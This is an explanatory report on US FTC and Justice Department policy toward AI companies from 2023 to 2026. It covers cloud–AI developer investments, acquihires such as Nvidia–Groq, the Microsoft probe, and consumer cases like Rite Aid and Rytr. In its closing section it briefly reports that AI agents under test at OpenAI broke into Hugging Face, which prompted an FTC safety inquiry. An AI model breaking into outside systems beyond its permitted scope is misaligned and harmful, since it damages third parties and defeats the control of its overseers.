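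Those purchases may also have the opposite effect. *Kill Zone* (2020), by Sai Krishna Kamepalli, Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales, found signs that investors put less money into similar startups after major acquisitions by Facebook and Google. The paper suggests that customers hesitate to adopt a new service if they expect a dominant platform to buy it and absorb its features, so the startup attracts fewer users and sells for less. Neither study covers Khan's term, and a fall in startup funding after 2021 would be hard to attribute to her because higher interest rates also reduced that funding.

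Ferguson has continued to challenge mergers. In November 2026 the FTC and 13 states sued to block the animal-health company Covetrus from buying its competitor MWI for $3.5 billion, and on December 2 the agency sued to stop a $5.5 billion merger of the uniform suppliers Cintas and UniFirst, as Robinson reports. Both suits concern mergers between direct competitors, the kind that Khan's FTC had the most success in stopping.

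## The inquiry into AI partnerships and the deals that followed

Premerger review applies when one company buys another. The largest technology companies have often obtained much of the benefit of buying an AI company without buying one. They have invested billions of dollars in AI developers that agreed to spend much of the money on the investors' cloud services. They have also hired startups' leaders and licensed the technology they built. Khan's FTC studied three of the investments but did not challenge them. Under her successor, the FTC is looking into the hiring deals, and the Justice Department is investigating the largest of those deals. A broad FTC investigation of Microsoft, which Khan approved in late 2024, was still active in mid-2026.

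### Orders to five companies

In January 2024 the commission voted 3–0 to send 6(b) orders to Microsoft, Amazon and Google's parent Alphabet, and to the two AI developers they had invested in, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. The three investors run the largest cloud businesses, which rent out computing power. According to the FTC, the companies had 45 days to hand over their contracts, their reasons for making the deals, and their analyses of the effect on competition. The agency also asked how much each investor could influence its partner's products and management.

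The companies supplied information until September 2024. The results appeared in the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report that the commission released on January 17, 2025, three days before President Trump took office. Staff compiled these publicly reported sums:

| Partnership | Invested | Developer's commitment to spend on the investor's cloud |
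|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, not counting any commitment tied to Amazon's latest $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

Anthropic had therefore promised to spend more with Google than Google had invested in it.

### How the money comes back

FTC staff called this arrangement "circular spending". Suppose a cloud company invests $4 billion in a developer, which agrees to spend all of it on the investor's cloud, and that providing the service costs $2.4 billion. The cloud company gets its $4 billion back as revenue, so it has spent a net $2.4 billion on a stake priced at $4 billion, and it loses only that $2.4 billion if the developer fails. One cloud company noted in its internal documents that it could also sell the computing capacity to others or use it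 itself if its partner could not pay.

That calculation holds only if the cloud company had capacity to spare. If other customers would have paid full price for the same chips, it gave up $4 billion in sales and saved nothing. AI chips were scarce at the time. Developers reported waiting months for them in late 2023, and Microsoft told investors in July 2024 that it was short of AI capacity. The arrangement was probably less of a bargain than it looks, although a guaranteed customer makes it safer to build a data centre.

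The internal documents suggest some connection between the investments and the cloud contracts, although at least one of the investors had said publicly that its own were separate matters, negotiated by separate teams. One cloud company listed the chance of a large cloud commitment first among its strategic reasons for a partnership.

AI developers got money, scarce chips and access to the cloud companies' business customers. Some also got discounts much larger than the cloud companies' advertised ones. FTC staff could not tell whether other large customers had privately negotiated similar prices.

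### What the investors gained

The investors took financial stakes in their partners without taking control. Amazon and Google held non-voting shares in Anthropic. Microsoft had a right to part of OpenAI's profits, reportedly up to $92 billion. FTC staff also found agreements that gave investors part of the developers' revenue, including revenue from customers who bought model access directly from the developers.

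Investors' influence varied by deal. At least one investor could expect advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until July 2024, and for more than three years one person sat on both companies' boards.

The terms of at least one partnership barred the developer from releasing a new model itself before offering it on its partner's cloud, and from attracting customers to its own service by giving them a much better model. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and built a supercomputer for OpenAI's use alone.

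The investors also learned how to build advanced AI. More than one partnership gave the cloud company access to its partner's models or training methods, and some included a right to sell products based on them. Engineers from one company could work at the other, and one respondent called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. At least one cloud company planned to train its own models on the output of its partner's models. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in 2023 that his company had the rights, people, computing power and data to carry on if OpenAI disappeared.

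Staff blacked out much of the evidence and left out many names to protect trade secrets. Many findings apply to "at least one" of the three partnerships, so readers often cannot tell which partnership contained which term. Taken together, the terms may describe a deal more restrictive than any the companies signed.

### Computing power, switching and secrets

One of the three areas staff listed to watch was that a cloud company with a stake in one developer might limit other developers' access to computing power. The reasoning resembles the FTC's case against Nvidia's purchase of Arm. If a cloud company earns $10 million a year from an outside developer and receives 30% of its partner's profits, turning the outside developer away would pay only if it raised the partner's profits by more than $33 million a year. Turning the developer away would achieve nothing if it could rent the same chips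 elsewhere.

The documents are clearer evidence of a shortage than of favouritism. In 2023 one cloud company wrote that it could not serve a growing number of startups that needed chips for short periods. Another document contains a complaint that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share. This suggests that big developers got served first, but they might have been even without an investor's help. Staff also thought the partnerships could leave the small number of engineers who know how to train the largest models concentrated in a few companies.

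Switching costs were another concern. A developer that has promised billions to one cloud has less to spend on others, and moving is slow. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to run its services on Microsoft's cloud and was apparently still moving them 17 months later. Amazon and Google design AI chips that are available only on their own clouds, so a developer that writes software for those chips has to rewrite it before leaving.

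Later events suggest that developers could loosen these ties, though doing so could be expensive. Anthropic was already using cloud services from both Amazon and Google. Four days after the staff report came out, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity and kept only the right to be offered the business first. It gave up that right in October 2025, in a wider agreement under which OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

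The third area was sensitive information. All three cloud companies develop AI models that compete with their partners'. One received weekly figures on its partner's revenue, along with news about the partner's customers. The cloud companies also run platforms that sell access to many developers' models (Microsoft's had nearly 1,700 in 2024), and they can see which ones are popular. Khan had made the same criticism of Amazon's marketplace in 2017. An AI developer may be better placed than a small merchant to negotiate limits on how a platform uses such data, but one internal document mentioned the risk of cloud companies "cloning" their partners' research.

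### The Republican dissent

All five commissioners voted to let staff publish the report, but the two Republicans objected to its section on areas to watch. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, called that section speculation and advised readers to skip it or treat it with "tremendous skepticism". He thought a study of three deals, done in less than a year, was too limited to support conclusions about the industry. But he welcomed the facts in the report and wanted the commission to make sure that large technology companies were not controlling AI developers as a way to reduce a competitive threat.

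Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, agreed with him. She also proposed future study of whether contracts between cloud companies and AI developers might restrict free speech in products consumers use.

Ferguson was right that the study could prove little. Staff had evidence only from the five companies, not from their competitors or customers, and acknowledged that they could not assess the effect on competition. They hedged nearly every sentence of the section he disliked. Khan was less careful, saying in an FTC statement that the report showed how such partnerships can create lock-in and deprive startups of what they need. Staff had raised these only as possibilities. Still, studies like this normally produce questions for investigators, and the FTC under Ferguson has continued to ask Microsoft's competitors about the company's AI business.

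Lexington Institute's *FTC Investigates AI Collusion*, an opinion piece, went further than Ferguson and argued that the agency had looked for harm and found nothing disturbing. But staff had not assessed whether anyone broke the law, so the lack of accusations does not show that no one did. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025), a law firm analysis, described the report's significance under the new administration as uncertain.

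### Funding challengers or extending the cloud companies' power

The case for the partnerships is that Google might have faced fewer serious competitors without them. Few investors could pay for the training of an advanced model in 2023. Google already had its own chips and DeepMind, the AI laboratory it bought in 2014. OpenAI and Anthropic had no chips of their own, and FTC staff found that cloud companies were by far their largest source of money and computing power. Microsoft and Amazon also had reason to want their partners to succeed, because they were competing with Google and each other.

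Critics reply that challengers who depend on the largest technology companies are unlikely to displace them. The partnerships may also have replaced competition that would otherwise have come from the investors themselves, though the evidence in the documents is mixed. Executives at one cloud company agreed that it made no sense to "double-spend" on developing AI when they had already invested in a partner. If an investor stops developing models for this reason, the market loses a competitor. But at least one cloud company wanted its partnership as a "bridge" until its own models caught up, and a partnership can add a competitor if the investor learns from its partner and then launches its own models.

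Economic theory does not settle whether closer ties between AI companies help or hurt. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a theoretical model of a developer, a business that adapts the developer's AI for its own product, and a rival developer that arrives later. As the business uses the first developer's AI, it learns to adapt it more cheaply. For example, experience might cut the cost of adapting the next version of model A from $10 million to $6 million, while adapting the rival model B would cost $8 million. The business would then stay with A, although B would be cheaper for a newcomer. If three-quarters of the saving from experience carried over to B, adapting B would cost $5 million and the business would switch.

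Xu and his co-authors then consider a merger between the first developer and the business. The merged company no longer pays a licence fee, so it uses and improves the AI more, but it commits to model A even if B is better suited. The merger benefits consumers when experience matters a great deal, but it can hurt them when experience matters little, because they lose the better alternative and gain little in return.

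The model also casts doubt on one possible cure for lock-in, requiring developers to disclose everything that would help customers adapt their AI. A developer may charge a low fee at first because it expects to keep the customer. If full disclosure makes the customer certain to leave, the developer has a reason to charge more at the start. This problem can disappear when customers can take their experience with them.

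These results help in judging a partnership in which a cloud company builds its partner's AI model into its own products, as Microsoft did with OpenAI's. They apply less directly to deals about computing power, because the economic model doesn't include a cloud company. The economic model also holds the quality of the AI constant, but in practice a much better rival can persuade customers to switch despite the cost.

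In *The Inference Bottleneck*, Besanson and Celani (2026) are more worried about integration. A company that sells inference, the running of a finished model to answer users' requests, may also compete with the businesses that buy it, for instance by offering its own AI assistant. It could then slow down their requests, give them new features late, or design its AI agents to choose its own services, all without raising its prices.

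The essay proposes to detect this by comparing the response times of the company's own products with those of outside customers who have similar contracts and locations. A gap of more than 15% that lasted a week would call for an explanation. Some gaps would be innocent, since a company's own products may run closer to its servers. A company that had become a gatekeeper would have to treat similar customers equally, much as Khan had proposed for online platforms in 2017. The essay describes what a company could do, but offers no measurements to show that any company has done it.

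The evidence so far favours the partnerships' defenders on AI models, because the investments helped two independent developers compete with Google. The critics have a better argument about cloud computing. OpenAI and Anthropic are among the largest buyers of computing power, and every commitment to Microsoft, Amazon or Google is business that a smaller cloud company cannot win. Staff also raised this possibility and noted that it could leave all developers with fewer suppliers.

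### Why merger review misses these deals

The deals were many times larger than $119.5 million, the value above which companies had to report most acquisitions in 2024. They escape review because the filing requirement applies to purchases of voting shares, assets or control. Non-voting shares, like the ones Amazon and Google held in Anthropic, do not count. Microsoft invested in a unit of OpenAI that had no ordinary shares, and a buyer of that kind of interest usually has to file only if it gains a right to at least half of the profits, or half of the assets if the business closes. Staff knew of no public statement that explained exactly what Microsoft owned.

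Hiring people does not count as buying an asset either. The agencies generally treat a licence to a technology as a purchase if it is exclusive, but not if the owner can still license the technology to others.

Khan had noticed the problem of unreported deals early. In September 2021 the commission published a study, begun under her Republican predecessor, of 616 acquisitions that Google, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft had made between 2010 and 2019 without having to report them. Khan said the agency should look for loopholes "unjustifiably enabling deals to fly under the radar". The longer premerger form adopted in 2024 did not close these loopholes.

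The FTC and the Justice Department can still challenge an unreported deal under Section 7 of the Clayton Act, which covers the purchase of any part of a company's shares or assets. But without a filing there is no waiting period, and by the time the agencies learn the terms, the money has moved and the staff have changed jobs. A partnership is also hard to challenge as a merger when the harm comes from a contract term, such as an exclusivity clause, rather than from ownership. The agencies can challenge such a clause as an unreasonable restraint of trade, but they have to show its effect on competition, which the FTC did not attempt to do in its 6(b) study.

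### Hiring the startup instead of buying it

In an acquihire, a large company hires a startup's key staff and pays to license its technology, and the startup carries on without them. The licence fee repays the startup's investors, so they have less reason to object when its founders leave. Meta's deal with Scale AI was a variant in which Meta bought a 49% non-voting stake. The sums below come from press reports or public statements.

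| Deal | Date | Sum | Known action by US agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection | March 2024 | About $650 million | FTC inquiry reported in June 2024; no case |
| Amazon and Adept | June 2024 | About $330 million | FTC questions reported in July 2024; no case |
| Google and Character.AI | August 2024 | $2.7 billion | Justice Department inquiry reported in May 2025; no case |
| Meta and Scale AI | June 2025 | $14.3 billion | No inquiry made public |
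| Nvidia and Groq | December 2025 | $20 billion | Justice Department investigation under way in September 2026 |

Inflection's chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, became head of Microsoft's consumer AI business. The head of Adept took over one of Amazon's AI units. As part of its deal, Google rehired Noam Shazeer, an engineer who had co-founded Character.AI, and made him one of three people in charge of its Gemini models.

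Meta's deal with Scale AI raised a different problem, because Scale prepared training data for several of Meta's competitors. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to run Meta's AI work, and Google and OpenAI reportedly cut back their business with Scale soon afterwards. This limited what Meta could learn about them, but it also weakened a supplier that other developers had used.

Groq designed chips for inference and competed with Nvidia, whose chips most AI developers use. On December 24, 2025, the companies announced that Nvidia would pay $20 billion for a non-exclusive licence and hire many of Groq's leading employees, including its chief executive, Jonathan Ross. Warren and Blumenthal (2026), two Democratic senators, told Nvidia that the deal appeared structured to evade antitrust scrutiny. Techzine's *U.S. investigates Nvidia’s acqui-hire of Groq* notes that the companies did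 not file the deal for review.

The Justice Department began its inquiry soon after the announcement, according to Free Press Journal. The department is examining whether the companies chose this structure to avoid a review. Premerger rules let the agencies disregard a structure adopted for that purpose and look at the deal's substance, but the purpose is hard to prove when licensing and hiring are both ordinary business. Nvidia has defended the deal as an example of "the American system working as designed". The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* considers this reply beside the point because it defends the result, not the structure.

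According to The Next Web, the government could seek fines but is unlikely to undo the deal. Fines alone would be a weak deterrent. The maximum penalty for failing to file is about $53,000 a day, so a full year's delay would cost a company about $19 million, roughly 0.1% of what Nvidia paid.

A challenge under Section 7 would also be difficult. Suppose Nvidia had 90% of the market for AI chips and Groq had 0.5%. Combining them would raise the concentration index by 90 points (twice 90 times 0.5), just below the 100-point threshold for presuming harm in the 2023 merger guidelines. The government would have to argue that Groq was likely to become a much stronger competitor. Khan's FTC lost the Within case on a similar prediction, although Groq already had a product on the market and Meta had none.

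Ferguson said in January 2026 that the FTC was beginning to examine acquihires like these "to make sure they are not an attempt to get around" merger review, according to Stocktwits' *US FTC To Reportedly Closely Review Big Tech Talent Deals From Startups*. Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026) welcomed the move and urged both agencies not to let companies escape the usual checks. Their examples included Google's 2025 deal with Windsurf, a maker of AI coding software, in which Google hired Windsurf's two founders.

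Ferguson blamed the Biden administration's aggressive enforcement for driving companies to this workaround. That is plausible for the deals of 2024, since a company that expects a long fight over a merger has a reason to avoid merging. But Meta, Google and Nvidia made the Scale, Windsurf and Groq deals after Khan had left. An acquihire is also faster than a merger whoever chairs the FTC, and a few months' delay matters a lot to companies racing to improve their AI.

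The agencies have to be careful not to object to people simply changing jobs. Khan's FTC tried to ban most non-compete clauses so that employees could leave for better jobs, as an engineer does when moving from a startup to Microsoft. The agencies could reasonably limit their review to deals in which the new employer also pays the old one, because that payment distinguishes an acquihire from ordinary recruitment. Congress or the FTC would have to write this test into the filing rules, with an exemption for small licences.

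### Dividing up the AI companies

In June 2024, according to press reports, the FTC and the Justice Department agreed to divide inquiries into the main AI companies, with the Justice Department leading on Nvidia and the FTC on Microsoft and OpenAI. This explains why the Justice Department is handling the Groq deal even though Ferguson had announced an FTC review of acquihires. The Justice Department had taken Google in the agencies' 2019 division, which is consistent with its interest in Character.AI.

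The FTC's most important AI inquiry since then has been part of a wider investigation of Microsoft. Fortune (2024) reported in November that the agency had interviewed Microsoft's competitors and partners for more than a year, then sent the company a civil investigative demand hundreds of pages long, which Khan had approved. The demand covered cloud computing, software licensing, cybersecurity and AI.

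Much of the investigation concerns bundling, or selling one product together with another. ProPublica had reported that Microsoft gave federal agencies free upgrades to its security products for a limited time, then charged for them once the agencies depended on them. Microsoft replied that it had designed the offer to avoid antitrust problems and wanted only to protect the government from foreign hackers. It called the FTC's demand too broad to be logical.

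Another question is whether Microsoft makes its software more expensive to use on other companies' clouds. Suppose a business already owns a Windows licence that it can use on Microsoft's cloud, where computing costs $105 a month. Amazon charges $100 for the same computing, but the business would need another licence there for $30. It will choose Microsoft at $105 over Amazon at $130, even though Amazon's computing is cheaper. Microsoft changed its licensing rules in 2019 and has since relaxed some of them, particularly for smaller European cloud companies. It argues that some of its products work less well on other clouds because the technology is different.

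About a third of the questions in the 2024 demand dealt with AI, according to Bloomberg's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026). They reflected a concern that Microsoft had cancelled some of its own AI projects after investing in OpenAI, and so eliminated a potential competitor. Staff asked about Microsoft's costs for training models and obtaining data as far back as 2016.

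This part of the investigation has probably become harder to turn into a case. Microsoft hired Inflection's team to build AI products, and OpenAI now buys computing power from other companies, including Amazon. The licensing and bundling questions have weakened less as grounds for a case. Windows and Office have held strong positions for decades, so the FTC would be less likely to lose on the timing rule, as it did against Meta.

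Ferguson's FTC has continued the investigation. Staff were meeting companies to gather information in early 2025, according to Fortune (2025). In early 2026 the agency sent demands to at least six of Microsoft's competitors, asking about licensing and about the bundling of AI and security features with Windows and Office. That June, *Microsoft could be the next Big Tech antitrust target* (Feiner, 2026) described the investigation as a sign that Microsoft's long reprieve from antitrust suits might be ending. The FTC has not announced a case. In October, technology managers in a survey covered by *Businesses are being steered to Azure by financial penalties* (Woollacott, 2026) were still calling on regulators to act. They said they stayed with Microsoft's cloud mainly to avoid extra fees.

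## Enforcement against AI products, from Rite Aid to Rytr

Khan's FTC brought its cases about AI products under consumer protection law rather than antitrust law. It barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition, investigated OpenAI, and sued companies that made false promises about AI. In December 2025, her successors set aside her order against Rytr, a company whose writing tool could produce fake reviews. They have continued to bring cases over deceptive AI claims, and in October 2026 they sent their own demands to OpenAI and Anthropic.

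### Rite Aid's facial recognition

Between 2012 and 2020, Rite Aid used facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. When the system matched a customer to a photo in its database, it alerted employees, who might follow the customer, search them or call the police. The FTC's *Rite Aid Banned from Using AI Facial Recognition* (2023) reports that the system falsely tagged people, particularly women and people of colour, in hundreds of stores. The company had not assessed the technology's accuracy or bias, and used it disproportionately in neighbourhoods where white residents were not the largest group, according to EPIC's *FTC Targets Rite Aid’s Discriminatory Use of Facial Recognition, Imposes 5-Year Moratorium* (2023).

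Even a fairly accurate system can produce mostly false alarms when few customers are in the database. Suppose 10,000 people enter a store and 10 of them are suspected shoplifters. The system recognizes 9 of the 10 but also wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, or about 100 people. Employees then get about 109 alerts, and roughly 11 in 12 are wrong. Rite Aid could have discovered such a problem by testing the system before telling employees to act on the alerts.

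The FTC called this an unfair practice. Employees had confronted and searched innocent people, which was a substantial injury. Customers could not avoid it, because Rite Aid did not tell them what the cameras were for. The agency also accused the company of breaking a 2010 FTC order on data security.

In December 2023, Rite Aid agreed not to use facial recognition for surveillance for five years. To resume afterwards, it would first need a programme to monitor the risks (Inside Privacy, *Rite Aid Settles FTC Allegations Regarding Use of Facial Recognition Technology*). The company disputed the allegations (Zboraj, *Rite Aid Banned From Using Facial Recognition as Part of FTC Settlement*) and said it had stopped using the technology years earlier. Rite Aid closed its last stores in October 2025, so the case now matters mainly as a warning to other businesses that the FTC may treat the careless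 use of an AI system as illegal, even if the company never lied about it.

### Deleting the model as well as the data

Rite Aid also had to delete the photos it had collected and any algorithms developed from them. The FTC had begun using this remedy shortly before Khan arrived. If a company trains a model on data it had no right to use, deleting only the data lets it keep the model, which is usually more valuable. The remedy became more useful after the Supreme Court's *AMG* decision made it harder for the agency to take a company's profits.

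| Company | What the FTC objected to | What the company had to delete |
|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, a photo storage app (2021, before Khan) | Using customers' photos to develop facial recognition after misleading them about it | The models and algorithms it had developed with the photos |
| WW International, formerly Weight Watchers (2022) | Collecting children's data through a weight-loss app without parents' consent | The data and any algorithms derived from it |
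| Ring, Amazon's home camera business (2023) | Letting employees watch customers' private videos, and training algorithms on videos without consent | Models and other products derived from the videos it had unlawfully reviewed |
| Rite Aid (2023) | Using facial recognition without reasonable safeguards | The photos and any algorithms developed from them |

The penalty can be far larger than the violation. Suppose a developer spent $50 million training a model on 1,000 datasets, one of which it obtained illegally. It usually can't remove only what the model learned from that dataset, so it has to discard the model and train a new one on the other 999. This gives developers a strong reason to check where their data came from, but a judge might consider the penalty excessive when the illegal data made little difference to the model. None of the four companies contested the remedy at a trial,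 so the FTC does not know how broadly courts would let it use the remedy.

### The first demand to OpenAI

In July 2023 the FTC sent OpenAI a civil investigative demand of about 20 pages, which The Washington Post published. The agency wanted to know whether the company had handled personal data carelessly or harmed people's reputations. It asked about a software bug in March that had let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations and might have exposed payment details. It also asked what OpenAI had done about complaints that ChatGPT had made up damaging claims about real people.

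OpenAI could answer an accusation of deception by pointing to its warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes. But those warnings don't help a person whom ChatGPT falsely describes as a criminal, and who may never have used it. Because that person could not have avoided the injury, the FTC might allege unfairness instead of deception. It would then struggle to prove that the harm outweighs the benefits of a product with so many uses. The agency has not announced a case from this inquiry.

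### Operation AI Comply

On September 25, 2024, the FTC announced five cases under the name Operation AI Comply. Orrick's *FTC Targets Unfair or Deceptive AI Practices With Five New Enforcement Actions* (2024) quotes Khan as saying there is "no AI exemption from the laws on the books".

Three of the cases were against Ascend Ecom, Ecommerce Empire Builders and FBA Machine, which sold online shops or training that would supposedly earn buyers large sums with the help of AI. The FTC said Ascend's customers lost at least $25 million. The fourth company, DoNotPay, advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". According to EPIC's *FTC Takes Action Against Businesses Using Unproven, Deceptive, and Fraudulent AI Systems* (2024), it promised the expertise of a human lawyer but allegedly never tested whether its chatbot provided it.

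The commissioners approved these four cases unanimously. Arnold & Porter's *FTC Unveils Expanded Crackdown on AI Abuses* (2024) describes them as a routine use of the agency's powers, because a false promise of easy money is deceptive whether or not the seller mentions AI. SIIA, the software industry's trade association, supported them in its *Letter to FTC on Rytr Order* (2024) but objected to the fifth.

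### A tool that could write fake reviews

Rytr sold a package of more than 40 AI writing tools for everything from essays to song lyrics (Ferguson, 2024, *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*). One of them, called "Testimonial & Review", wrote consumer reviews from a short prompt. If a user typed only "dog shampoo", the tool might write that the user's dog had a shinier coat and had stopped scratching. The FTC alleged that reviews with such invented details would almost certainly be false if users posted them. Some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews.

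The complaint, which Lekas quotes in a piece for SIIA, charged that Rytr had given its customers the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive others. It also charged that a service intended to quickly generate unlimited reviews with false content was itself an unfair practice.

The idea behind the first charge dates back to at least 1922, when the Supreme Court upheld an FTC order against a manufacturer that labelled underwear as wool when much of it was cotton. Shopkeepers knew what the labels meant, but their customers did not, and the court held the manufacturer responsible for giving the shops the means to mislead them. Those labels were already false when they left the factory, whereas a review written by Rytr's tool could deceive nobody until a user posted it, and the user could correct it first. Kelley Drye's *Amidst AI Crackdown Hype, FTC Stakes Out Aggressive New Position on Unfairness*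 therefore argues that direct liability for what someone else might do, not AI, was the new element.

The three Democrats, including Khan, voted for the case, and the two Republicans, Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, voted against it. Rytr neither admitted nor denied the charges. It agreed to stop offering the review tool, a decision that Nelson Mullins' *Rytr or Wrong* calls a practical way to avoid litigation with the government.

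Ferguson argued that banning a tool because someone might use it for fraud was "inconsistent with our precedents and common sense". Honest customers could use it to put their real opinions into better English. The other dissent, *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2024), objected to using settlements to establish claims that a court would probably reject. Holyoak pointed out that the FTC had no evidence that users had posted any of the reviews and had not weighed the tool's benefits, as the unfairness test requires.

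### Was the order justified?

The FTC's case depended less on what users might do than the dissenters suggested. Unlike a blank document, Rytr's tool invented a satisfied customer whenever a user gave it too little information. No honest shopper needs to generate tens of thousands of reviews. Once fake reviews are online, websites and regulators have to find them among millions of real ones, so it is easier to stop them where they are produced. The order also placed little burden on Rytr, which could keep selling all its other tools.

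But the FTC had to show that the tool caused substantial injury or was likely to, and it had not identified any shopper misled by the reviews. Removing the tool also did little to protect shoppers, because anyone who wanted a fake review could ask a general chatbot for one. If Rytr's tool was illegal because it made up details, the chatbot seemed to be illegal too.

The dissenters had the better argument about the case the FTC brought, but the agency could have brought a narrower case about the heaviest users. A company can see when one subscriber generates thousands of reviews, which is good reason to suspect fraud. An order could have required Rytr to limit the number of reviews and to stop adding experiences that users had not described. Honest customers could still have used the tool, and other developers would have had a clearer idea of what the law required.

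### Setting the order aside

In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, which directed the FTC to review the previous administration's investigations and all the agency's final orders. The FTC was to seek to change or cancel any order that would "unduly burden AI innovation", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*. That December, the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, the first company to benefit from the directive.

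By then Ferguson was chairman, and he and fellow Republican Mark Meador were the only commissioners left (Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025)). On December 22 they reopened the order and set it aside. According to Alston & Bird, an FTC rule allows this when the public interest or a change in facts or law calls for it, and Rytr consented.

Ferguson and Meador gave two reasons. The first, which Ferguson had argued in his dissent, was that the facts in the complaint did not amount to a violation of Section 5. The second was that the order gave consumers no benefit and so unduly burdened AI innovation. The second reason is weaker because the order bound only Rytr, which had already withdrawn the tool. The order could burden innovation mainly by making other developers worry about similar cases, and the commission could have removed that worry by announcing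 that it no longer accepted the theory.

According to Mondaq's *No More Rytr's Block*, the commission has adopted a different test, which holds a toolmaker liable only if it "knows, or has reason to know" that customers will use the product unlawfully. Hogan Lovells expects the agency to require evidence of consumer harm before it calls an AI product unfair (*In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*, 2025).

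Fake reviews remain illegal. In August 2024, a month before the Rytr case, all five commissioners approved a rule against writing, buying or selling them, including ones written by AI. Fox Rothschild's *FTC Dismissal of Settlement with AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* notes that the FTC sent companies a letter reminding them to comply with the rule. So the commission kept Khan's rule but gave up her attempt to hold the maker of a writing tool responsible for fake reviews.

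### Deceptive claims and companion chatbots

The FTC has treated the other Operation AI Comply cases differently. In February 2025, under Ferguson, it finalized an order requiring DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and stop claiming, without evidence, that its chatbot could do a lawyer's work. In its statement about Rytr, quoted in JD Supra's *Restrictions Imposed on Use of FTC “Means and Instrumentalities” Liability*, the agency promised to keep pursuing companies that deceive consumers about what their AI can do.

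The FTC has brought new cases over companies' claims about their AI products. In April 2025 it accused Workado of falsely advertising that its tool could detect AI-written text with 98% accuracy. In an independent test on ordinary writing, the tool was right 53% of the time, little better than chance. That August the FTC sued Air AI, which had told small businesses that its software could replace their customer service staff. These cases need no new legal theory, because the agency only has to compare what a company promised with what its product did.

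In September 2025 the FTC opened a broader inquiry into companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or romantic partner. Parents had sued AI companies after teenagers who confided in chatbots died by suicide. The commission sent 6(b) orders to Alphabet, Character.AI, Meta, Instagram, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how they tested their chatbots for harm to children, enforced age limits, used what people said in conversations and made money from user engagement.

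Khan had used the same kind of order to study AI partnerships. The inquiry into companion chatbots suits Ferguson's approach to AI because it lets the agency gather evidence of harm before accusing anyone. It also examines whether a chatbot can hurt users by holding their attention too well, which the FTC had not asked OpenAI about in any detail in 2023.

### Overriding state AI laws

In a December 2025 executive order on state AI laws, President Trump also gave the FTC a task it did not have under Khan, which was to explain how Section 5 applies when a state requires developers to alter the "truthful outputs of AI models". The two commissioners approved a proposed policy statement on July 1, 2026, and asked for comments by the end of the month.

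Their main example was a Colorado law meant to prevent AI from discriminating in hiring and other important decisions. The FTC reasons that customers expect an AI system to be as accurate as possible, so a developer deceives them if it secretly steers the answers toward another goal. In the agency's view, this breaks federal law even if the developer does it to obey a state law, so federal law overrides the state law "to the extent it conflicts". *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* (Rozen and Godoy, 2026) reports that the warning extends to companies that train chatbots to avoid discriminatory answers.

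The argument assumes that correcting for bias makes a system less accurate. The National Consumer Law Center, which represents low-income consumers, rejects that assumption in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*. Suppose a company trains a hiring tool on the past decisions of managers who turned down women as well qualified as the men they hired. The uncorrected tool accurately predicts whom those managers would have chosen, but a corrected one may better predict who will do the job well, which is probably what an employer wants to know. In other cases a correction could reduce accuracy by any measure, so the FTC would need to look at each system rather than presume deception.

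The claim that federal law overrides Colorado's has another weakness. The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) accepts that a developer may avoid deceiving customers by telling them clearly that its system pursues other aims, so a developer could obey both Colorado and the FTC. Courts usually require a real conflict before they find that a federal law implicitly overrides a state one, and the FTC's policy statements do not bind them.

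Some groups that dislike state AI laws also oppose the proposal. The free-market R Street Institute agrees with the FTC that more than 1,800 pending AI bills, most of them in the states, could burden companies with conflicting rules. But its *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026) warns against letting the agency police what AI systems say. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (Noble and Tsukayama, 2026), the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth.

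The proposal is hard to reconcile with the Rytr decision. Ferguson had objected to the case because it rested on possible harm, yet the new statement could lead developers to abandon safeguards over possible deception. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *CTRL + ALT + DECEIVE* (2026) finds a gap between the agency's usual cases, which involve unfounded claims about products, and its new concern with ideology. The usual law could cover a developer that advertised an unbiased system and secretly trained it to favour one party, but it would be much harder to accuse a developer of deception if it had only tried to reduce discrimination and promised nothing about its methods.

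### The investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic

The FTC's most ambitious AI inquiry since Khan's departure is about safety. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. On September 30 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) reports that the inquiry began that summer. A senior official told Reuters that Ferguson was already concerned about the companies, but that the attack made the matter more urgent (*FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). The agency also planned to seek information from METR, a research group that evaluates AI models.

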